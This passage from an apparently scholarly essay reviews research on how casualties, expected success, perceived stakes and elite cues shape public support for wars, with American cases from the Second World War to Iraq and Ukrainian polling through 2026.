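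Gelpi replied in the blog's comments that he and his colleagues had repeated the analysis separately for Republicans, Democrats, people who approved of Bush and people who didn't. Expected success had the largest effect on casualty tolerance in all four groups, and the model fitted best among those who disapproved of Bush. This is good evidence that party loyalty alone does not produce the result. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because Democrats also differ in how they feel about a war, and those who like it more could answer every question more positively.

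The paper also used a simultaneous equations model, which tries to estimate influence in both directions. The results indicated that beliefs about success affected tolerance for deaths. But such a model needs a third factor that affects expected success and has no separate effect on tolerance. Berinsky recalled that an early draft had used general support for the military as this factor. That is a doubtful choice, since people who admire the armed forces may accept more or fewer deaths for reasons unrelated to the chance of winning. Gelpi conceded that the method depended on such assumptions.

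Berinsky and Gelpi also disagreed about what to explain. Berinsky measured support for the war instead of casualty tolerance, and his results differed from Gelpi's. Gelpi defended casualty tolerance because it concerns whether to continue a war, while a question about support may also pick up views on whether to have started it. That is a fair reason, but it narrows the claim. Expected success may explain why people are willing to continue a war without explaining why they call it a mistake.

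In a comment on Mystery Pollster's *Iraq the Vote* (2005), a political scientist working with Erik Voeten reported early results showing that events and casualties in Iraq explained much of the change in the war's perceived success but little of the change in support for it. This suggests that perceived success is not just another measure of support, since the two would then have changed together. The finding is also a problem for Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, whose argument implies that support should change with perceived success. They could reply that people were judging success so far, and can revise that judgement without giving up hope of winning.

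Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, argue that leaders' rhetoric and events in the war both shape public opinion, and that their relative influence changes during a war. If they are right, expected success could be a real cause of support even though leaders partly create that expectation.

An experiment could test the direction of influence. Researchers would randomly assign people to be told that a mission had either a good or a poor chance of success, then compare how many deaths each group accepted. Gelpi and Berinsky agreed in 2005 that experiments were the best way forward. Two years later, Gelpi and colleagues mentioned in *Iraq the Vote* that they had run experiments that identified the effect of success on casualty tolerance, but the paper gives no results from them.

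Such experiments need care because a war that will probably succeed also sounds shorter and less deadly. Participants who accept 1,500 deaths when told that success is likely may do so because they doubt the toll will go much higher. In a real war, the public has no reliable probability of victory and has to guess it from the news, including the death toll. If rising deaths persuade people that a war is failing, then deaths reduce support by lowering expected success, and a regression that holds expected success constant will miss part of that effect.

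### Operations that succeeded and operations that failed

The results of whole operations help show whether success affects support or the reverse, since public enthusiasm in the United States is very unlikely to have decided a brief invasion of Panama. Eichenberg collected 1,092 poll questions about 22 episodes between 1981 and 2005 in which the United States used force or considered using it. He compared average support before and after the fighting, and listed both figures alongside the number of American deaths, including those from accidents.

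| Operation | US deaths | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 23 | 40% | 75% |
| Kosovo | 0 | 46% | 56% |
| Gulf War | 383 | 62% | 65% |
| Iraq after major combat (to February 2005) | 1,484 | 61% | 51% |
| Lebanon | 265 | 44% | 21% |
| Somalia | 43 | 72% | 41% |

The order of this list doesn't match the death tolls well. Support rose slightly after the Gulf War, in which more Americans died than in Lebanon and Somalia combined. Support for intervention in Somalia collapsed after 18 US soldiers died in a disastrous battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, although about as many had died in Panama. Eichenberg concluded that once the fighting starts, the public judges an intervention by its outcome.

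His regression supports the same conclusion. Across all the episodes, more deaths went with higher support, because several of the popular successes involved deaths. More deaths went with lower support in Lebanon, in the occupation of Iraq and, less certainly, in Somalia, but with higher support in the first weeks of the Iraq war. The Iraq results match the three-phase analysis of Bush's approval, though the two studies cover the same war and so are not independent evidence.

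Some changes in support partly reflect changes in the wording of poll questions. Wording probably explains most of the apparent rise in support for air strikes on Libya in the 1980s, from 17% beforehand to 68% afterwards. The only two Libya questions that Eichenberg classed as being about political change inside the country also averaged 17%, while those about restraining Libya averaged 70%. Early questions about Somalia mentioned getting food to hungry people, but pollsters later dropped that phrase as the mission turned into a hunt for warlords.

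In Lebanon, Somalia and occupied Iraq, Americans died, success was elusive, and the United States had become involved in another country's internal conflict, a kind of mission that Bruce Jentleson had found to be unpopular from the start. Because all three factors were present in each case, Eichenberg could not say which reduced public support the most.

The successful wars have a similar problem. Panama and the Gulf War were over within weeks, so the public learned the result before it had much time to tire of the fighting. They show that Americans forgive deaths in a war that has been won. Accepting deaths for years in the expectation of victory is harder, and among the episodes with heavy losses, only Iraq tested whether Americans would do it.

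### Opinion on Iraq after 2005

The argument about success soon reached the White House. Feaver joined the National Security Council staff in 2005, after presenting the group's analysis of Iraq polls to the administration. That autumn Bush gave a speech that emphasized victory and published an accompanying strategy document. As Mystery Pollster recounts, Scott Shane of the *New York Times* noticed that the document's file properties listed "feaver_p" as the author. The White House then confirmed that Feaver had helped conceive and draft the plan.

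The speech followed a year of bad polls on the war for Bush. The public had been evenly divided over the decision to go to war the previous winter. In December 2004, 48% approved of it, and in February 2005, 46% called it the right thing to do, according to polls in PolitiFact's *Iraq war polls*. By late June, only 39% rated Bush's handling of the war as good or excellent, and in September disapproval of his handling passed 60%.

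Gelpi denied that Bush could rally the public just by saying "victory", and later events supported his view. Public backing for the Iraq war fell over the following year, despite the talk of winning, as violence between Iraqis escalated.

Individual successes temporarily improved the ratings of Bush's handling of the war. Klarevas estimated that the capture of Saddam Hussein in December 2003 raised them by 10 to 15 points and the Iraqi elections of January 2005 by 7 to 10, with each gain lasting about six weeks. The killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, brought another 7 to 10 points in June 2006, but that gain seemed to last only two weeks. Klarevas suggested that news of the 2,500th American death had displaced it. Good news about the present seems to have had little effect on what people thought of the war as a whole.

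Klarevas believed that the polls of 2006 refuted the theory. In December 2005, 60% of Americans had said that the United States would ultimately win in Iraq. In polls by Gallup, CBS News, Pew and NBC between March and June 2006, 54% or 55% still expected some form of eventual success. Yet about 60% disapproved of how Bush was handling the war. Klarevas argued that expected victory could not drive support if most people expected success and most disapproved anyway. He thought that Americans were asking what good a victory would do after more than 2,500 deaths.

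Both majorities can exist without many people holding both views. If 55% expect success and 60% disapprove, the overlap can be as small as 15%, the same share that had called the war wrong but winnable in October 2004. More generally, Gelpi and Reifler said their claim was about changes in opinion, not its level. Since October 2004, expected success had fallen by about 10 points and disapproval had risen by about 10. They thought the remaining optimism explained why half the public still wanted to keep troops in Iraq until the situation was stable, despite the public's low opinion of the president's performance.

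The reply answers Klarevas's objection but does little to confirm the theory. American deaths had also grown two and a half times since October 2004, so deaths could explain the same figures. Gelpi and Reifler accepted that they could not distinguish between the two explanations just by looking at the trends. Their measure of the decline in optimism also compares their own question with other pollsters' questions, and wording alone can shift answers about success by more than 10 points.

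Their dispute about milestones had a clearer result. Klarevas thought tolerance had dropped sharply when deaths passed 500. In October 2003, 32% of respondents would accept 500 deaths but not 5,000. In February 2004, soon after the milestone, only 19% would accept 1,000 but not 5,000. But the lower limit in the question had doubled between the two polls, as Gelpi and Reifler pointed out, so part of the drop came from asking about more deaths. They looked instead at the 1,000th death, which the news media covered far more heavily in the autumn of 2004. Between March and October of that year, the share of the public willing to accept 5,000 deaths rose from 23% to 33%. Tolerance would have fallen if people reacted automatically to round numbers. But the election campaign may explain the rise just as well as any improvement in the outlook for the war does, because Republicans had strong reasons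 to defend Bush's record that autumn.

The "surge" in Iraq was the best test of whether better prospects can restore support for a war. In January 2007 Bush announced he would send more than 20,000 extra troops. American deaths remained high until the summer, then fell sharply. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought the military effort was going well rose from 30% in February 2007 to 48% a year later. The share who expected the United States to eventually succeed rose only a few points, to just over half, and the share who wanted to keep troops in Iraq rose slightly, to just under half. The share who thought the invasion had been the right decision stayed at around 40%.

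Americans noticed that the war was going better, but most did not change their opinion of it. In April 2008, well after deaths had fallen, a record 63% told Gallup the war was a mistake. Willingness to stay rose slightly, as Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler would predict from a small rise in expected success. Their October 2004 estimates also suggest why the surge did not raise it further. Moving from certain failure to likely success raised the chance of accepting more deaths from 23% to over 90% among people who thought the war right, but only from 20% to 50% among those who thought it wrong, who were the majority by 2007.

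## What people believe is at stake

*Perceived stakes* are what people believe they would gain or lose by the outcome of a war, and they determine how much a public is willing to sacrifice. A likely victory matters more to people who think it would achieve something important.

### Three kinds of aim

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson argued that Americans judge a military operation mainly by its purpose, which he called its principal policy objective. Eichenberg recounts that Jentleson distinguished three such objectives in that article and a later one with Rebecca Britton. *Foreign policy restraint* means using force against an adversary acting aggressively towards the United States or its interests. *Internal political change* means using force to influence who governs another country, by propping up a friendly government or overthrowing a hostile one. *Humanitarian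 intervention* means bringing emergency relief to people suffering from famine or another large disaster.

Jentleson and Britton compared American support for six interventions in the 1990s.

| Aim | Support if the United States acts alone | Support if it acts with others |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian intervention | 63% | 62% |
| Foreign policy restraint | 57% | 48% |
| Internal political change | 34% | 41% |

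Changing another country's politics had the least support either way. Bruce Russett and Miroslav Nincic had found a similar gap in 1975, when Americans were far more willing to help a country under attack from abroad than to help a government facing an insurgency. Few Americans died in El Salvador or Nicaragua in the 1980s, but military involvement there stayed extremely unpopular, so deaths can't explain the low support.

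Jentleson gave two reasons for the ranking. Resisting an aggressor has more support in international law than meddling in another country's internal affairs, and success is easier to recognise when the aim is to push an invader back over a border than when it is to build a stable government. The second reason concerns the chance of success rather than the value of the aim. Eichenberg also suspects that, since Vietnam, Americans have expected other people's civil wars to be long, costly and inconclusive. The polls therefore show which missions Americans prefer, but not how much they value each aim.

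Most wars also have more than one aim, which makes them hard to classify. In December 1998 Gallup asked about air strikes on Iraq and mentioned that Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors, so the aim sounds like restraint. In August 2002 CBS News asked about military action to remove Saddam Hussein, which is internal political change. The war that followed was supposed to do both. Classifying each question separately puts Iraq in two categories, but a researcher who classifies whole wars has to pick one. Aims can also change during an operation, as they did in Somalia. A researcher who already knows how popular a war was may unknowingly choose the category that fits its popularity.

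### Putting a price on an aim

Eric Larson of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described public support as a "constant rebalancing of the benefits and prospects for success" against likely and actual costs. A simple version of this idea is an inequality. A person favours fighting on as long as

p × V > C

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of achieving the aim instead of conceding it, and C is the losses expected from now on. Past losses matter only as evidence about future ones. We can put V and C in the same units by defining V as the number of further deaths a person would accept if those deaths guaranteed success.

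Suppose someone thinks that a limited aim abroad is worth 2,000 deaths and that their own country's survival is worth 2 million. The table shows what they would decide about each war as the outlook gets worse.

| Chance of success | Further deaths expected | Limited aim | National survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | Continue (limit 1,000) | Continue (limit 1,000,000) |
| 50% | 1,500 | Stop (limit 1,000) | Continue (limit 1,000,000) |
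| 10% | 1,500 | Stop (limit 200) | Continue (limit 200,000) |

If one bad battle raises the forecast from 500 deaths to 1,500, this person stops supporting the limited war. The same increase doesn't change their support for the war for survival, even though they regret each death equally in both wars. There, 1,500 deaths would become too many only if the chance of success fell below one in a thousand.

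A poll records whether people support a war, so a rising death toll changes the results only when it passes the number of deaths some people will accept. If nearly everyone's limit is far above the expected toll, casualty sensitivity will be close to zero, even among people who hate the losses. Multiplying the chance of success (p) by the value of what is at stake (V) also fits the October 2004 survey on Iraq, in which expecting success mattered most to people who thought the war was right.

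The model's weakness is that nobody can observe V directly. It is circular to infer high stakes from a public's willingness to keep fighting and then use those stakes to explain that willingness. A proper test needs separate evidence of what people value, and it has to account for the harm that conceding could bring. For example, people who expect an occupying army to kill or deport them won't think that surrender saves lives.

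### Somalia and the Second World War

In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries during a famine. By the following autumn they were hunting the militia leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Within days of the battle in Mogadishu that October, President Bill Clinton announced that US forces would leave by the end of March 1994. Public support fell from 72% to 41%, and Eichenberg found that it fell further among women than among men.

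About 405,000 American service members died in the Second World War, compared with 43 in Somalia. Yet early in 1944, 77% of Americans told Gallup that they did not expect to regret entering the war. The United States had entered it after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on the United States, and from early 1943 its declared aim was its enemies' unconditional surrender.

That 77% and Somalia's 41% are not directly comparable. The 1944 question asked people to predict how they would feel later, and they answered before the Normandy landings and most of the American deaths. Pollsters then used quota sampling, in which interviewers choose whom to approach but must fill a set number of places for each type of person. Their samples under-represented poorer people and black Southerners. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise the war in front of an interviewer.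 These problems could shift the result by many points, but they could hardly explain why so many people backed a war in which American losses were several thousand times those in Somalia.

It is hard to say that the stakes caused the difference in public support between World War II and Somalia, because the two wars differed in other ways. By 1944 the United States was winning, its leaders were largely united, and it had been attacked first. In Somalia the mission had changed, its success was in doubt, and Congress was already pressing for withdrawal. Somalia also isn't a reliable guide to other wars of choice. In a 2005 study for RAND, Larson and Bogdan Savych found that Americans responded very differently to casualties in Iraq.

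### Would Ukrainians trade territory for lives?

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Most Ukrainians see the war as an attempt to destroy their nation and state, according to Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable* (2026). Ukraine is therefore the main recent test of whether people who believe their nation's survival is at stake still weigh the losses from fighting.

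*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022. Respondents chose between strategies for the war, each with a stated outcome and stated costs. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 2,580 new respondents between December 2024 and January 2025. Half of them considered the next three months, as in 2022, and the other half considered a full year with higher costs.

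| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Territory | No concessions; recognise Crimea as Russian; recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian |
| Political outcome | Full autonomy; neutrality, with no chance of joining the EU or NATO; a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 |
| Military deaths | Three months: 6,000; 12,000; 24,000. One year: 40,000; 80,000; 160,000 |
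| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | Three months: 0%; 5%; 15%. One year: 5%; 10%; 45% |

The outcomes mattered far more than the costs, in both rounds.

| Result | July 2022 | December 2024 – January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on the chance of choosing a strategy | −36 points | −31 points |
| Effect of ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
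| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| With that outcome excluded, chose full territorial integrity whatever the cost | 72% | 65% |

When two strategies led to different outcomes, each cost changed respondents' choices by less than six points. When the outcomes were the same, respondents put real weight on saving lives and avoiding a nuclear strike. They evidently cared about deaths, but most first considered who would govern Ukraine and where its borders would be.

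Dill and colleagues call this categorical resistance, meaning that people rule out certain outcomes whatever the consequences. They contrast it with a logic of proportionality, in which people accept more deaths for a better result. They found no evidence that people gave deaths less weight when a strategy promised more territory or autonomy.

This is strong evidence that Ukrainians value independence very highly, but weaker evidence that they refuse to make trade-offs at all. Someone who subtracts costs from benefits would give each death the same weight whatever the outcome, so finding that the weight of costs didn't depend on the outcome doesn't rule out ordinary cost-benefit thinking. If people value independence highly enough, small differences in cost would also matter mainly when the outcomes are equal. To test whether people would accept any cost for independence, a study would have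 to present costs high enough to change most people's minds.

The harsher one-year version comes closer to such a test, and high military deaths had no greater effect in it than in the other version. But in both versions the highest death toll was four times the lowest, and the researchers described the three levels as about half, the same as, or twice an earlier toll. People who respond to proportional increases, as on Mueller's logarithmic curve, would react equally to both versions. The comparison therefore can't show that Ukrainians would ignore deaths no matter how many there were.

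The experiment also told people what each strategy would achieve. In a real war they have to guess, and the share of Ukrainians who believed Ukraine would win fell from 97% at the start of the invasion to 88% by the end of 2024, according to polls by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation.

### Fighting on or negotiating

Gallup has asked Ukrainians each year whether their country should fight until it wins or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible. In 2022, 73% wanted to fight until victory and 22% wanted talks. By July 2025 those shares had almost reversed, to 24% and 69%. Gallup's *Ukrainian Support for War Effort Collapses* (2025) reports that support for fighting on fell in every region and demographic group. The shares had changed little by April 2026, when they were 24% and 66%, according to Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026).

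The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a Ukrainian pollster, instead asks how much longer people are ready to endure the war, and its results look quite different.

| When KIIS asked | Ready to endure "as long as necessary" |
|---|---|
| Start of the invasion to May 2024 | 71–73% |
| October 2024 | 63% |
| March 2025 | 54% |
| December 2025 | 62% |
| January 2026 | 65% |
| April 2026 | 48% |
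| July–August 2026 | 61% |
| September–October 2026 | 62–63% |
| November–December 2026 | 55% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, and Ukrainska Pravda's *How much longer are Ukrainians willing to endure war* (2024). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war, determined to fight on* (2026) covers March 2025 to January 2026. The figures for the low in April and the recovery that followed come from Aris (2026), *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*, and Doluda (2026), *Despite intensified Russian attacks, 62% of Ukrainians ready to endure war*. The latest figure comes from Grushetskyi (2026), *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*.

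The latest drop came mostly from people becoming unsure. The share who gave no answer rose from 11–13% in October to 18%. The share who said they could endure only a few months to half a year rose from 21% to 24%, a change within the margin of error. Grushetskyi, who directs KIIS, suggests that Russian attacks on civilians, political troubles and the start of winter contributed to the drop.

KIIS doesn't interview people in occupied areas or those who have gone abroad since the invasion began. The people least willing to endure the war may be among those who left, in which case the polls overstate the resolve of the population as it was in 2022. People may also hesitate to tell a telephone interviewer during a war that they want to give up.

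In mid-2025, about 60% of Ukrainians told KIIS they would endure the war as long as necessary, while 69% told Gallup they wanted negotiations as soon as possible. If both samples represent the same population, at least 29% held both views. The two are compatible, since a person can hope for an early settlement and still refuse a bad one. Gallup asked people to choose between complete victory and prompt talks, so its results can't distinguish those who would settle for less than victory from those who would accept defeat.

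### Wanting talks and accepting Russia's terms

In 2025, Gallup reported in a headline that Ukrainian support for the war effort was collapsing. Russia Matters' *Polls Show Ukrainians Increasingly Want End to War* (2025) pointed out that Ukrainians did not want the war to end on Russia's terms, although a slightly larger share of Ukrainians than of Russians wanted a negotiated end. Babel's *KIIS* (2025) reported that when KIIS asked Ukrainians just before the Gallup poll about the terms in Russia's memorandum on ending the war, 82% rejected them and 10% would accept them.

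Since May 2022, KIIS has also asked whether Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace quickly and keep its independence, or should give up none under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and independence is at risk. In one early wave, 84% said Ukraine should give up none (Ukrainian News Agency, *84% Of KIIS Respondents Consider Territorial Concessions To Achieve Peace With Russia*). That share had fallen to 50% by February–March 2025 (UNN, *Half of Ukrainians are not ready to make territorial concessions*, 2025) and was 53% that December (Pohorilov, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line*, 2026).

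"Giving up territory" can mean several things, and KIIS has tested some of them by describing different terms to different respondents. The 2025 results below come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* (2025) and the 2026 results from Grushetskyi.

| Proposed terms | Reject | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| **September–October 2025** | | |
| Freeze the front line without recognising Russian ownership | 56% | 35% |
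| Officially recognise some territory as Russian | 67% | 24% |
| Hand over territory that Ukraine still controls | 71% | 19% |
| **November–December 2026** | | |
| Cede the rest of Donbas for unspecified Western guarantees | 61% | 33% |
| Withdraw from Donbas first, then receive limited guarantees | 75% | 19% |
| Western troops deploy first, with a duty to repel any new attack | 51% | 42% |

The last three rows all involve losing the same land, yet opposition differs by 24 points between the weakest and strongest guarantees, well beyond the seven-point margin of error for each group. Some Ukrainians seem to care less about the land itself than about whether giving it up would let Russia attack again. Support was higher for a more generous package. In March 2026, 61% told KIIS they would back a deal with territorial concessions if it also brought EU membership by 2027, security guarantees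 and reconstruction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* (2026). The positive framing noted in the title may have raised that number.

### Do existential stakes make deaths irrelevant?

Ukrainians' readiness to endure the war fell as deaths rose, which suggests that fighting for survival does not remove casualty sensitivity altogether. Dill and colleagues put Ukrainian military deaths at about 12,000 in the first three months and 80,000 by December 2024. Mueller's curve, in which support falls 15 points for every tenfold rise in casualties, would imply, as a rough benchmark, a fall of about 12 points over that period. KIIS found that readiness had fallen 8 to 10 points from its early level by October 2024 and 17 to 19 points by March 2025.

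The total decline was therefore about as large as Mueller's curve would predict for an American war in Asia, or larger. Mueller tracked whether people thought a war was a mistake, while KIIS asks whether they are willing to endure more of it, so the match could be a coincidence. But the polls don't support the idea that a public fighting for its survival never tires of war.

They give little support to a simple casualty effect either, because the timing is wrong. If deaths came at a steady rate after the first three months, Mueller's curve places about 11 points of the 12-point fall before May 2024, but readiness to endure had not changed by then. It fell later, when the death toll was growing slowly in percentage terms, and then rose 13 points between April and the summer of 2026 as more soldiers died.

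Expected success probably explains part of this. By 2024 the front had barely moved since Ukraine's successful counteroffensive of 2022, and American aid had become more contentious. According to the Ukrainian outlet 112.ua, KIIS found that 77% of those who thought Russia was running out of resources were ready to endure as long as necessary, compared with 52% of those who thought its resources were limitless. Even in a war for survival, then, willingness to continue is linked to beliefs about winning. But determined people may come to believe that Russia is weak because they want to keep fighting, so the gap can't show how much expectations matter.

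Ukrainians also have both territory and independence at stake. Between the two rounds of the conjoint experiment, the penalty for ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk shrank by two-fifths, while the penalty for a Russian-controlled government shrank by about a seventh. "Fight until victory" may have lost so many supporters because victory can include recovering all the lost land. Few people became willing to give up independence. In October 2026 KIIS asked what Ukraine should do if Russian strikes left people without power, heat and working sewers for parts of the winter. *Ukrainernes motstandsvilje holder seg høy* (Berger, 2026) reports that 76% said it should keep fighting and 15% said it should comply with Russia's demands, even if that meant defeat.

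## How leaders and news shape the meaning of losses

In the explanations so far, people weigh deaths against the chance of success and the value of winning. Berinsky doubts that most people know enough to do this. He argues that they instead follow *elite cues*, signals from political leaders that citizens use to form their own opinions. In his view, deaths reduce support mainly by turning politicians against the war.

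### What people know about the death toll

In the summer of 2004, when about 900 US troops had died in Iraq, Berinsky asked Americans how many had died. Few knew the total, and only slightly more came within 20% of it, according to *Echoes of Vietnam?* (Boettcher and Cobb, 2006). Berinsky also told some respondents, chosen at random, the true figure, but this made no detectable difference to their support for the war. His 2007 article found "little evidence that citizens make complex cost/benefit calculations", as quoted in *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*, a summary on the political science blog Good Authority.

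The experiment shows that correcting people's estimates of the death toll does not change many minds, but it is weaker evidence about whether the deaths themselves do. Someone who had guessed 800 learned almost nothing from hearing 900, and people may react to a sense that soldiers keep dying without having a number in mind.

In other surveys, the public looks well or badly informed depending on how the answers are scored. In February 2007 the Associated Press asked 1,002 adults how many Americans had died in Iraq. According to *The first casualty of war* (2009), their median guess was 2,974, close to the true figure of about 3,100, but they greatly underestimated Iraqi civilian deaths. Boettcher and Cobb asked American students a similar question in February 2005, when the total was 1,464. The median guess was 1,000, and only 15% of the students came within 20% of the true number. A median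 can be close to the truth even when most individual guesses are far off, because high and low guesses cancel out.

Public knowledge of the death toll also depends on the news. In August 2007, 54% of Americans knew roughly how many US troops had died in Iraq. By March 2008, as news coverage of the war and public interest in it declined, only 28% did, according to Pew Research Center's *Awareness of Iraq War Fatalities Plummets* (2008). Another 35% put the total at about 3,000 when it was nearly 4,000. Support for the war barely changed in those months, so people evidently did not need a current figure to maintain their opinion. Even following the war closely may not improve knowledge of the toll. In a later survey, 42% knew the Iraq total, by then about 4,300, and people who followed the war very closely did no better than everyone else, according to Heimlich's *Knowledge of Troop Deaths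 in Afghanistan*.

### When leaders agree and when they split

Berinsky built on the work of John Zaller, a political scientist who explained how opinions spread from politicians to the public. News about a war consists largely of what prominent politicians say about it. People who follow politics hear more of these messages and know which side each speaker is on. If leaders of both parties back the war, attentive people in both parties hear mostly reasons to support it. If the leaders split, attentive people accept their own side's message and reject the other's, so the two groups' views move apart. People who pay little attention hear few of these messages, and their views change less. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* call the effect of agreement among leaders the mainstream pattern and the effect of a split the polarization pattern.

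This account predicts who will change their mind as well as how many. *In Time of War* (Berinsky, 2009) tested it on American polls from the 1940s. Berinsky scored respondents on factual questions, such as which country controlled Gibraltar, and compared supporters and opponents of President Franklin Roosevelt. The table gives his estimates for the least and most informed people in each group.

| Position | Roosevelt supporters, least → most informed | Roosevelt opponents, least → most informed |
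|---|---|---|
| Send Britain more supplies if it would otherwise lose (October 1940) | 84% → 93% | 80% → 94% |
| Helping England win matters more than staying out of the war (January 1941) | 31% → 73% | 35% → 44% |
| Reject a peace that lets Germany keep its conquests (June 1941) | 52% → 76% | 56% → 47% |
| Reject such a peace even if German generals remove Hitler (August 1943) | 76% → 98% | 69% → 91% |
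| Refuse peace talks with the German army if it overthrows Hitler (January 1944) | 57% → 86% | 46% → 72% |

In the first half of 1941, many Republican politicians opposed Roosevelt's policy of helping Britain at the risk of war, and informed opponents of Roosevelt were far less willing than his informed supporters to take that risk. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor that December, leaders of both parties backed the war, and in both groups better-informed people were more likely to support it. Roosevelt's opponents had not simply become loyal to him, since they still disagreed with his supporters on other issues. In February 1944, 52% of his best-informed opponents wanted the next administration to concentrate on working with business, compared with 18% of his best-informed supporters.

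The evidence for a split in 1941 is uneven. A test of whether information affected the two groups differently is decisive for the June question about peace but inconclusive for the January one. Pearl Harbor changed the facts and united politicians at the same time, so either change could explain the agreement that followed. Berinsky argues that the attack mattered less than people think, because support for intervention had already been rising in response to how leaders described the fighting.

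The October 1940 poll is useful because it was taken before anyone had attacked the United States. The Republican candidate for president, Wendell Willkie, also favoured aid to Britain, and information raised support for aid about equally on both sides. That fits the theory well, although it is easier to agree on sending supplies than on risking war. American losses can't have caused the division that followed in early 1941, because American forces were not yet fighting.

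Berinsky found a similar contrast in 2004 among Americans who were asked about both the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that each war had been worth the cost. For Iraq, which divided politicians, the gap was wider among people who knew more about politics. For Afghanistan, on which the parties mostly agreed, the estimated gap hardly changed with political knowledge.

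Public opinion in the months before the invasion of Iraq is harder to explain. Few prominent American politicians spoke against the war, yet many Democrats opposed it. According to Good Authority, Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino argue that some of these Democrats took their cue from foreign leaders whose objections received wide coverage. Berinsky argues that people can also take cues from politicians they dislike, so Bush's support for the war led Democrats to oppose it. Both explanations are plausible, but together they make the theory much harder to refute, because almost any opinion will match some leader's position or its opposite.

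Eric Larson's 1996 study *Casualties and Consensus* covered six American operations from the Second World War to Somalia. According to Boettcher and Cobb, it treated agreement among political leaders as one influence on public support, alongside benefits, prospects and costs. Agreement sustains support despite losses because people with doubts hear no trusted politician voicing them. Once leaders disagree, the public tends to divide along the same lines. Larson noted that support remained high in the Second World War and in Panama even as casualties rose.

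Those two operations also succeeded, and the first had enormous stakes, so six cases can't show how much of the support came from agreement among leaders. Leaders may also agree because a war is going well. That would fit Larson's account, in which citizens and politicians respond to the same benefits and costs, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that leaders are the main cause of public support.

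### How far leaders can redefine events

Baum and Groeling tried to reconcile the two accounts with what they call the elasticity of reality, meaning how far leaders can make the public's picture of a war differ from what is happening. At the start, the president knows far more than anyone else, and the public has little information to check official claims against. As the war goes on, people learn more, and critics can use that information to offer a competing picture. Baum and Groeling drew on news coverage of Iraq from 2003 to 2007, a survey of their own and more than 200 other polls.

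Their argument also implies that events lose influence as reports accumulate. Suppose someone's view of a war is the average of all the reports they have heard. The tenth report makes up a tenth of that view and the hundredth only a hundredth, whether it covers a presidential speech or a victory. A change has to last before it shifts the average much. This would explain why the fall in American deaths after the surge improved people's view of the fighting but not of the war. Baum and Groeling allow that a sustained change in events may eventually restore the influence of both events and rhetoric.

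Berinsky's estimates from Pew polls provide a rough check. Respondents rated how well the military effort in Iraq was going, from 0 (not at all well) to 1 (very well). The figures below are derived from his regressions and apply to men who are not black.

| | January 2004 | August 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans very interested in politics | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Republicans with little interest | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.22 |
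| Democrats with little interest | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Democrats very interested in politics | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.27 |

The most interested partisans were furthest apart at both dates, as Zaller's theory predicts, and the gap between them grew from 0.29 to 0.40. More information did not bring them closer to agreeing on the facts. But all four groups became more pessimistic, including the Republicans who would have heard most of Bush's assurances. Party messages explain the gap between the groups much better than they explain the decline in every group's ratings. The simplest explanation for the decline is that people noticed the war was going worse.

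### How the news covers the dead

Most citizens learn of deaths in a distant war through the news, so any effect of those deaths on their opinions depends on what the news reports. Althaus, Swigger and colleagues (2014), in *Uplifting Manhood to Wonderful Heights?*, examined every war story in the *New York Times* on 125 randomly chosen days during the two world wars, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Only 11% of the 1,977 stories mentioned American deaths at all, and 2% gave substantial attention to their number or rate, while 8% mentioned wounded Americans.

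The amount of coverage had little to do with the number of deaths. An average of 297 Americans died each day in the Second World War, 18 in Vietnam and two in Iraq, yet stories about Iraq were almost twice as likely to mention American deaths as stories about Vietnam. About a third of the stories that mentioned American deaths named someone who had died, and nearly half of those only listed names. Psychologists have found that people feel more for a single identified victim than for a group or a statistic, so such impersonal reporting probably softened the effect of the news.

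Althaus and colleagues went too far in concluding that the usual theory of casualties and opinion is invalid because the news does not carry the information the theory requires. Their sample contains 211 stories that mention American deaths, or 1.7 a day, and 41 that dealt with the scale of those deaths, or about one every three days. A regular reader of the newspaper would have known that Americans were dying and had a fair chance of seeing a running total. Althaus and colleagues also acknowledged that they studied only one newspaper and had no opinion data to compare with its coverage.

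Their earlier article, *Assumed Transmission in Political Science* (Althaus, Swigger and colleagues, 2011), is more damaging to the theory. It found that mentions of American deaths were unrelated to how many Americans had recently died. Deaths were mentioned more often in reports of combat and less often when the war was going well, whatever the actual losses. Reporters rely heavily on officials for stories, and officials running a war have little reason to dwell on its dead. The public may therefore hear most about deaths during setbacks. If so, a drop in support after such coverage could reflect the deaths, the setback or both, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of casualties from that of expected success.

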